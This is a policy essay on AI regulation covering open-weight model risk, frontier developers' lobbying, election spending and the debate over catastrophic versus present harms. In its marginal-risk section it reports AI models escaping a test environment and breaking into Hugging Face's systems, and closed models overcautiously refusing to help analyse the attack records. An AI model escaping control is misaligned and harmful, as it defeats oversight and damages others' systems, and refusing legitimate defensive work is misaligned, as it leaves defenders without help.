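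AISI thinks the gap matters because it gives defenders the kind of head start that Project Glasswing offered. A gap of a few months is useful to a bank with a large security team but may be too short for a hospital that updates its systems once a year.

### Marginal risk

Both sides often argue about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already possible. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 serious cyberattacks a year with existing tools and would carry out 1,050 after the release of a new open model. The marginal risk is 50 attacks, even if the criminals use the new model in 400 of them, because they would have carried out the other 350 without it. If defenders use the same model to prevent 80 attacks, the release reduces harm overall.

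Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this reasoning in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found existing research insufficient to measure the marginal risk of open models. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used similar reasoning that year when it advised against restricting open weights. It recommended that the government watch for evidence of greater danger.

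Supporters of openness compare a new model with what attackers already have, including search engines, older open models and closed models they can trick. They can also argue that if a Chinese developer has already published an equally capable model, stopping an American developer from doing so does little to hinder attackers and deprives American startups of a local alternative. Amodei partly agrees, saying that a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models would not hinder criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

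Sceptics of openness instead compare an open model's release with a world in which the same ability exists only behind safeguards. On that comparison, the first open model to reach a dangerous level adds a great deal of risk, and later ones add much less. Always using the latest release as the baseline can also hide cumulative risk. If each of ten releases raises the number of attacks by 5%, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%.

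How much open weights help defenders is probably the hardest part of the calculation to estimate. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Axios, commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse records of the attack because the material looked dangerous, so it used open models on its own computers. The incident is good evidence that overcautious closed models can fail defenders. It also undermines the idea that closed models are safe because outsiders can't download them. But it does not show that publishing the weights of the OpenAI models involved would have helped attackers less than open models helped Hugging Face.

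Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than software attacks. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days. A marginal risk that is acceptable for hacking could therefore be unacceptable for biology, and a single rule for all "open models" would be poorly suited to one of the two.

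### Five Forum members sign for open weights

The July 2026 letter was a response to a ban on Chinese open models that the Trump administration was reportedly considering. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3. Fortune (2026) described the signatories as a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft. The letter began with 25 signatories and had more than 270 by 3 August. By then Amazon had joined Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in signing, which left Anthropic as the only member of the Frontier Model Forum that had not signed.

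This is strong evidence against the claim that incumbents are publicly united against open models, but weaker evidence about what each company wants. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company saw open source as a way of "democratizing access", but within a national framework, which it had not spelled out. In the same article, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks warned that scrutiny of these models could amount to regulatory capture. OpenAI then signed the letter with little fuss, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

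Signing did not require OpenAI to change much. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions" and a ban on open weights, but do not name a bill or rule out testing before release. They also recommend efficient, specialised models for most tasks and frontier models for the hardest ones. A company can agree with all of this while giving away a modest model and charging for its best one. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that Google and OpenAI still depend on selling closed models, the business that Anthropic was left to defend.

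Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, described how many signatories also stood to gain. Nvidia's largest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, want to rely less on its chips, so the many organisations that run open models could become more important buyers. Replit, which sells coding tools built on other companies' models, would benefit from cheaper ones, and its president hoped that Chinese models would "apply some price pressure". OpenAI had recently had to work closely with the government before releasing a model, and may have feared a precedent for letting officials decide which models companies can offer.

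A company's sources of revenue do not always predict whether it signed. Transformer reported that Microsoft gets most of its AI revenue from OpenAI, and that Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Both would lose if free models took OpenAI's customers. But they also rent out the computers that businesses use to run open models, so they may expect to profit either way.

If closed developers have tried to suppress open models in Washington, they have had little success so far. Transformer reported that the administration considered sanctions on Chinese open-model companies but backed off after Silicon Valley objected. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported progress on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Supporters still consider access worth defending, and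 Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reported a new appeal from the Business Software Alliance on 2 December.

### When the same test is harder for open models

Anthropic's alternative probably deserves the closest attention from open-weight developers. Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones from startups and universities. He also wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. He disputes the signatories' claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access favours defenders, and would rather rely on test results.

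A testing rule like this sets the same requirements for every developer, and an open-weight developer could comply with it, but it would affect open and closed models differently. Suppose an open model and a closed model can both help a novice make a pathogen. The closed developer can add a filter, show that it blocks nearly every attempt, and release the model. The open developer's model has to be safe without a filter, because users can remove one. This disadvantage for open developers would benefit Anthropic's investors, but it follows from a real difference in risk. Under the three-part test for capture, a critic would have to show that the rule burdens open models more than this difference justifies.

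Better techniques could narrow the difference. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which might make open models safer. In August, Thinking Machines Lab outlined a staged release plan as a safe path to open weights. A regulator could also let a developer offer a capable model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, after defenders have had time to prepare.

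The regulator would need to choose the waiting period carefully. If developers had to wait until someone else had published an equally capable model, each release would add little risk, but an open model could never be the first to reach a new level of capability. If every country enforced the rule, no one could publish first and the wait would never end. A fixed period, or one that ended when the owners of important systems had made their repairs, would avoid this problem.

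## What the leading companies have lobbied for

In their letters, testimony and political donations, the leading companies have mostly supported lighter rules rather than barriers to entry. This record is better evidence of their intent than the fact that they could profit from such barriers. Companies that sell closed models could profit from rules that hold back open ones, and large developers could profit from rules that small ones cannot afford to follow.

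### Telling the motives apart

A company that wants to use regulation as a barrier to entry would support binding duties, prefer those that cost every developer about the same, and resist exemptions for small developers, since those are the companies it wants to burden. A company that wants to escape regulation would oppose binding rules or try to weaken them, recommend voluntary commitments, and ask Congress to override state laws without putting much in their place.

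A third possibility is that a company's leaders sincerely fear what they are building. They would also support binding rules, so their public statements would look much like those of a company trying to keep out competitors. The difference should show in which exemptions they support, because people worried about catastrophe have little reason to insist that a startup with a harmless model do the same paperwork as Google.

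Lobbying against exemptions can be much stronger evidence of a company's motives than endorsing a bill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of barrier-seeking companies and 80% of sincere ones would endorse a certain safety bill. An endorsement would then multiply the odds that a company is seeking barriers rather than sincere by 0.75, a small change. But if 50% of the barrier-seekers and only 5% of the sincere companies would lobby against an exemption for startups, such lobbying would multiply those odds by ten.

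The table lists positions that current members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have taken, with the motive that each fits best.

| Date | Proposal | Positions | Fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | EU AI Act | OpenAI opposed treating general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, and Google and Microsoft took a similar line | Escape |
| May 2023 | US licensing agency | OpenAI's Sam Altman asked senators to create one | Barrier or sincere fear |
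| July to August 2024 | California SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, then gave guarded approval | Escape, with Anthropic mixed |
| March to June 2025 | Federal preemption | OpenAI and Google asked for it. Anthropic opposed a ten-year freeze on state laws | Escape, except for Anthropic |
| July to August 2025 | EU code of practice | Every member signed except Meta | Escape for Meta, unclear for the rest |
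| August to September 2025 | California SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Sincere fear for Anthropic, partial escape for OpenAI |
| June to December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised the bill's fines. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the act once the governor had agreed to sign a revised version | Unclear |
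| June 2026 | Federal framework | OpenAI proposed mandatory tests without a power to block release, plus preemption. Anthropic proposed tests with a power to block | Disputed |

### Europe, and the licence Altman asked for

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page white paper on the AI Act. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023) quotes the white paper's statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system "by itself". Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use a model for high-risk purposes rather than on those that build general-purpose systems.

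OpenAI's interest in such a change is more simply explained by a wish to avoid the duties itself than by the barrier strategy. The change would have moved costs from large companies to others that are often smaller, but those smaller companies are mostly customers, and a developer gains little by making its customers' products more expensive.

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, contrasted this lobbying with the company's public calls for stronger guardrails. A month before that report, Altman had urged Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke their licences. This proposal is the most likely of those in the table to keep competitors out.

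Altman's later remarks suggest that OpenAI did not change its mind in the eight months between the white paper and the testimony, or that it quickly gave up any idea of using licensing to keep out competitors. About a week after the hearing, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, a threat he soon withdrew. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

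The European lobbying was more persistent and perhaps more successful. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* judged that the lobbying had worked, because the text EU legislators approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and gave foundation models more limited duties. Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights said OpenAI "got what they asked for", according to International Business Times.

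That lobbying meets the effort part of the three-part test for capture, but not the part that requires the effort to have changed the outcome. Google and Microsoft were asking for much the same thing, and legislators may have found the argument persuasive on its merits. The final act also puts duties on general-purpose models, so the developers did not escape regulation entirely.

### Opposing one California bill and accepting the next

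OpenAI (2024) opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, although the bill should have appealed to a company looking for a barrier to entry. Startups and their investors said it would hurt them, and the largest developers could easily have afforded its safety plans. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that he supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely, but that Congress should regulate it because it concerned national security and competition with China. He warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and suggested that states concentrate on matters such as biased hiring, deepfakes and data centres.

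Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. His objection is strong because waiting for federal law would have left developers without duties like SB 1047's in the meantime. Kwon endorsed a federal bill to give the new US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, but Congress was nowhere near imposing such duties. The letter does not rule out other motives, since a company could sincerely prefer one national rule, and a company seeking a barrier to entry might prefer a national one to a Californian one. It does show that OpenAI opposed a strict law when one was within reach.

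Business lobbies took a similar view. The day after Kwon's letter, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto, arguing that the bill's requirements were premature and would duplicate federal efforts.

In July 2024 Anthropic said publicly that it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It asked them to narrow the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred and to drop a planned new regulator. Legislators made several of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. A company that wanted the bill to burden its competitors would have had little reason to weaken its enforcement, although the changes also reduced the burden on Anthropic itself.

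A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat developers as compliant if they had joined the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. None of these letters asked California to put heavier duties on small developers, and SB 53 exempts them from most of its requirements. The barrier theory therefore fails the most informative part of the test in California.

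The capture critique is no better supported in New York. In June 2025 Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that the RAISE bill could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations, and said this was a risk to smaller companies. That December, Transformer reported in headlines that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn the bill into another SB 53 and had gutted it. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed the revised bill. Their approval is little evidence of what they would have done if Hochul had insisted on the original version.

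### What should replace the state laws

The case for preemption is reasonable, because complying with fifty different state laws would be expensive and a startup can afford fewer lawyers than Google can. But if a company wants consistent rules rather than an escape from regulation, it should care what the national rule contains and not be content with one that requires very little.

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and Google also asked for preemption. Neither company proposed anything as binding as SB 1047 in return. Amodei opposed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that Congress considered that summer, calling it too blunt. According to NOTUS, bipartisan opposition defeated efforts to limit state laws twice in 2025.

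By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing more oversight in a blueprint for federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt state law. Large developers would undergo annual independent audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block a release, and the developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline.

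Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that preemption could take effect immediately while the tests might take years to develop. There are no agreed ways to measure some of the dangers the blueprint covers, such as loss of control, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the methods with the companies. If Congress passed everything together, working state laws would lose force before anything could replace them, and OpenAI would escape regulation for a few years, whether or not it had intended to.

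The blueprint also includes a promise not to lock "today's industry structure into law". Khan was unconvinced, because OpenAI had not said where the threshold for the duties would be set or who would pay for compliance. Audits and evaluations could impose costs on a startup just as it reached the frontier. That risk is a reason to examine any bill based on the blueprint, but an unspecified threshold is weak evidence of a plan to exclude anyone.

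Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published a framework modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse releases that failed its tests. Of all the companies' recent proposals, this one fits the barrier theory best, because a power to block releases is the kind of rule most likely to delay a startup until its money runs out. Anthropic, which releases frontier models every few months, would also be subject to that power. Amodei's exemption for less capable models would protect most startups, but not one that had just caught up with the leaders.

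### Sacks accuses Anthropic

The best-known accusation of capture came before either framework. In October 2025 Clark published an essay on his hopes and fears for AI that compared AI to a mysterious creature rather than a predictable machine. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging startups.

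Clark called the attack perplexing and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei published a longer reply. He said that Anthropic preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state laws, that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He argued that it would make no sense for the company to damage them.

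Amodei's argument about customers doesn't apply to every startup. Anthropic could want to help a customer that builds an accounting tool on its model, Claude, while hindering a startup that trains a competing frontier model. The exemption is a better answer because it covers both kinds of startup until they are large.

Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's part in the state laws. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, and Anthropic began by asking for weaker enforcement. In New York, its co-founder had criticised the bill. Anthropic did campaign for SB 53 and against preemption, but supporting a state law does not show that it caused it. Sacks would have had a stronger case eight months later, when Anthropic asked for the federal government to have the power to block releases.

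### An election with frontier money on both sides

Companies and their executives also try to influence who gets elected. In the 2026 midterms they did so mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts these groups by their backers and beliefs.

| Group | Main backers | Aim | Result in November |
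|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation and a federal law that preempts the states | Lost all three competitive races it had picked, and won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First network | Anthropic ($40 million to a linked non-profit), Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
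| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Less political power for the AI industry | All ten candidates they targeted lost |

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on federal races. Groups that want lighter rules spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million, or 61%.

Other totals are higher because they count different things. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker's figure of $79 million for spending by AI super PACs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, but recipients may not spend everything they receive. White (2026), in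 *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, included the cryptocurrency industry. Transfers between committees can also inflate a total. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future passed $10 million to each of two affiliates in the second quarter, so adding up all three committees' outlays would count that money twice. The federal figures, however, leave out state elections, for which Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025.

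The two sides' largest direct clash was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in a June Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to Stan, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

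Brockman's donations are in tension with OpenAI's blueprint. In the month the company recommended the RAISE Act as a model for Congress, a network that Brockman, its president, had helped fund was spending millions to keep one of the act's authors out of Congress. Brockman gave the money personally, and he could accept the amended act while disliking that author's wider plans. Still, the blueprint alone gives an incomplete picture of OpenAI's leaders.

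Scott Wiener won a House seat with Public First's support, although Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* described him as despised by many of Leading the Future's backers for his work on SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 53 requires very little of startups, so resentment of it among startup investors suggests that at least some of them object more to the direction of regulation than to its current burden.

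Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, a swing that helped the Democrats Public First backed and defeated the Republicans it backed. White found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning.

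The donations are better evidence of intent than the results are. Leading figures at two FMF members funded opposite policies on preemption, which is hard to reconcile with a common plan to use regulation to shut out competitors. Anthropic said it gave its first $20 million because the recipient resists federal efforts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). A sceptic could call the money an investment in a barrier to entry, and its size does not refute that. Campaign Legal Center puts Anthropic's value at close to $1 trillion, and $40 million is about 0.004% of that.

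### What companies write to regulators

Companies also respond when federal agencies invite written comments before making a rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-funded participants gain control of a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in AI policy.

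They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, attachments and copies from mass campaigns. They used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against documents they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length and for differences between organisations and between topics.

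Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, civil-society groups 2.3 times as many and universities 2.4 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, and other organisations cited their own work about as often. Of the 779 organisations, 38 produced 55% of the self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses.

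Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This counts against a crude version of the charge, in which companies overwhelm officials with studies. But citations are a poor measure of technical information, because a developer can describe its own unpublished test results, which no university could supply, without citing anything. The study also groups all businesses together, so its results could be quite different for the few companies that build frontier models.

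The team also did not measure whether comments changed any rule. The earlier research they review is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. If businesses do influence rules while citing so little, they may be relying on their standing, or on meetings that a count of comments would miss.

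### Why a company's position can hide its motive

A company may endorse a bill because it expects the bill to pass anyway. Endorsement earns goodwill and perhaps a say in the details, and the company loses nothing if the outcome is already settled. OpenAI and Anthropic praised the RAISE Act once its outcome was settled, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote, when its support could still affect the result.

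Company endorsements of federal bills will probably become harder to interpret. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Democrats feared Republicans would rush through a bill of their choosing, possibly the FRONTIER Act, before the new Congress met. Since the election, Hashim has judged strong legislation much more likely. A company that supports a moderate federal bill now may sincerely want it, or may just prefer it to whatever Congress would pass in 2027. The same endorsement would have been easier to interpret in 2024, when Congress seemed unlikely to act.

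Companies can also support a measure in public while lobbying privately to weaken it. OpenAI's European white paper stayed private for nine months and became public only because a journalist obtained it. Meetings are harder to trace than documents, and trade associations can make arguments that their members would rather not make under their own names. Companies were content for people to read most of the letters that are now public, so the public record probably makes developers look friendlier to regulation than they are. The same secrecy could hide attempts to burden competitors, though it is hard to believe that a company would openly oppose SB 1047 while privately working to make it stricter.

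People within a company also want different things. An engineer at OpenAI may want strict testing, while the sales staff want an early release and the lawyers want one federal set of rules instead of fifty state ones. The position in the letter is a compromise among them, so it may not have a single true motive.

The barrier theory would have the evidence it now lacks if a company's private comments on the FRONTIER Act showed it asking Congress to lower the revenue threshold so that more startups had to pay for audits. A request to delay the audits or remove CAISI's deadlines would instead be evidence that the company was trying to escape regulation.

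## Whether a focus on catastrophic risk displaces present harms

AI ethics critics worry about which subjects get rules at least as much as they worry about companies lobbying over what the rules say. They argue that frontier coalitions treat safety as the prevention of catastrophe, which draws the limited attention and money of officials, researchers and donors away from the harm AI already does. The companies benefit because courts can make them pay now for copied books or an injured user, but not for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

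A shift in attention from present harms to catastrophic risk would be hard to detect because it would consist mostly of laws that nobody drafted and studies that nobody ran. Companies could cause it without asking for changes to any bill.

### The critics' case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the social and environmental costs of large language models. The paper's four listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, promptly distanced themselves from the letter. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals,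 according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published the reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. It traces AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and calls for regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. The four also objected to the Future of Life Institute's longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they associated it with space colonies and trillions of digital people. Mitchell objected on moral grounds, saying in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

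At that point the dispute was mainly with safety campaigners, who wanted the companies to stop. Four months later the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) launched, and Bender made the same argument against its founding companies. She told the Financial Times that they were trying to avoid regulation by claiming they could regulate themselves. She said fear of machines taking over was a distraction from data theft, surveillance and the spread of gig work. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed wrongful arrests, defamation, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination among the harms that deserved regulators' attention instead.

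The broadest protest came on 30 October 2023, two days before Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 organisations wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most (Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, 2023). In a passage quoted by UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, they called it a "closed-door event, overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules.

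The letter criticizes both the summit's subject and its guest list, and fixing one would not fix the other. Ministers could have invited the unions and still talked only about bioweapons, or discussed biased hiring software with only executives.

Evidence from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, complicates the critics' case. AI Now took the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that industry had persuaded government to follow its expertise. But it also noted how hard much of the industry fought California's SB 1047, a bill that covered only catastrophic harm from the largest models. If companies talked about catastrophe simply to deflect attention from other harms, a law confined to catastrophe should have suited them. The evidence better fits the narrower charge that companies like talking about catastrophic risk as long as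 it doesn't lead to binding rules.

Some people who work on present harms deny that these have to compete with catastrophic risk for attention. VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser in the Biden White House, cited a working group's view that present harms and future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

### What the Forum counts as safety

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) defines safety narrowly. Its launch announcement listed four aims, the last of which was to help use AI on "society's biggest challenges". Its current three tasks omit that aim, and its work concentrates on weapons and advanced cyber threats. The rating scheme it published in November 2026 grades jailbreaks for cyberattacks, so it would not cover a jailbreak that made a model rank job applicants by race.

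The FMF states its narrow definition openly, and specialised bodies are often useful. An association that studies aircraft engines can do good work without negotiating cabin crews' pay. The FMF's definition does damage only if governments or donors adopt it as the definition of AI safety in general and then assume the whole subject is being addressed.

The FMF itself handles too little money to plausibly cause large-scale displacement. The AI Safety Fund, which the FMF now administers, awarded a little over $9 million in its first two rounds of grants. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten American foundations would put more than $200 million, over 20 times as much, into AI work in the public interest, including the protection of workers and civil rights. Other donors spend far more than the FMF on catastrophic risk, so this comparison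 is weak evidence about philanthropy as a whole. But there is no sign that the founding companies would have given their share of the $9 million to research on discrimination without the fund.

Google's treatment of two of the critics also suggests that companies can neglect research on present harms even without a focus on catastrophic risk. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Two months later, Google dismissed Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team with Gebru. Both departures came more than two years before the FMF was founded.

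### Where researchers put their effort

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) provide the critics' best evidence on research in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to help class 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that arise once people use a product. To avoid counting joint work twice, they divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

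| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Hallucinations, factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, addiction, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright and attribution | 3 | 2 |

High-risk uses of this kind were the subject of 67 company papers (4% of the companies' research on generative AI) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities'). Strauss and colleagues also found that company research increasingly concentrated on aligning models (training them to behave as intended) and testing them before release, and that only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias.

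Most of the other 96% of company papers had nothing to do with catastrophe or any other safety topic. Safety and reliability made up only 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. Alignment is also a broad category, and much of the work in it trains models to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, which customers pay for.

The differences among topics suggest commercial motives. Universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies overall, but the two groups published nearly the same number on hallucinations and errors. On misinformation, universities published more than six times as many. A developer loses customers when its chatbot invents facts, whereas propaganda written with a chatbot's help mostly harms other people. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk, but their counts don't show how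 much each contributes, and commercial incentives alone are enough to explain the pattern in the table.

Their keywords also miss much of what the ethics critics care about, including surveillance and the conditions of the workers who label training data. The counts cover only public research. Companies monitor how people use their products and keep most of the results private. Strauss and colleagues would address this by giving outside researchers access to the data.

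A later count, in *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), had rather different results. The paper searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences, which published about 18,000 papers in 2025. Unreliable information and discrimination were the most common safety topics, well ahead of malicious uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The paper also searched the technical documents for seven series of models and found that developers had treated discrimination as a main concern from the start, although weapons and cybersecurity had become more prominent in the last two years.

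This is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of catastrophe has pushed discrimination off researchers' agenda. The test is incomplete, because Chalkidis and Søgaard did not count papers about losing control of AI, which may be the largest part of catastrophic-risk research. The present harm they found most neglected was damage to users' thinking or mental health, which Bender and Hanna did not emphasise. Only ten of the 18,000 papers concerned it, and none dealt with deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising.

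One explanation they suggest is that companies study discrimination partly because the law already forbids it. They admit that their explanations rest heavily on their own perception, but if this one is right, a new legal duty would redirect research more reliably than asking the FMF to broaden its scope.

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that safety researchers have neglected labour by concentrating on misuse and existential risk. It cites a study in which online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. These declines are good reasons to study AI's effect on jobs, but they don't show that anyone would have studied it if safety researchers had not focused on misuse and existential risk.

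### What frightening headlines do to public concern

The claim about public attention is the only part of the displacement argument that anyone has tested by experiment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the risks and benefits of AI.

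Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how it affected their ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
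| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone, so they applied a correction. Only the rise of 0.18 remained significant afterwards. The fall of 0.42, the one result that favours the distraction theory, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

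This is good evidence that a few alarming articles do not make people care less about bias or job losses. Years of alarming coverage might have a different effect. The scales also let participants express strong concern about both kinds of risk, since they could give each a nine.

Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to hold the public's attention, and therefore an inefficient way for a company to distract voters from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction had not produced lasting engagement.

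Legislators, however, do not divide their time in proportion to public concern. They hear from the people who get meetings with them, depend on a small staff, and have few days to pass legislation. Voters could remain worried about biased hiring software while a committee spent its year on bioweapons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals that does not settle whether catastrophic risk draws funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed about industry influence named setting officials' agendas more often than any other channel.

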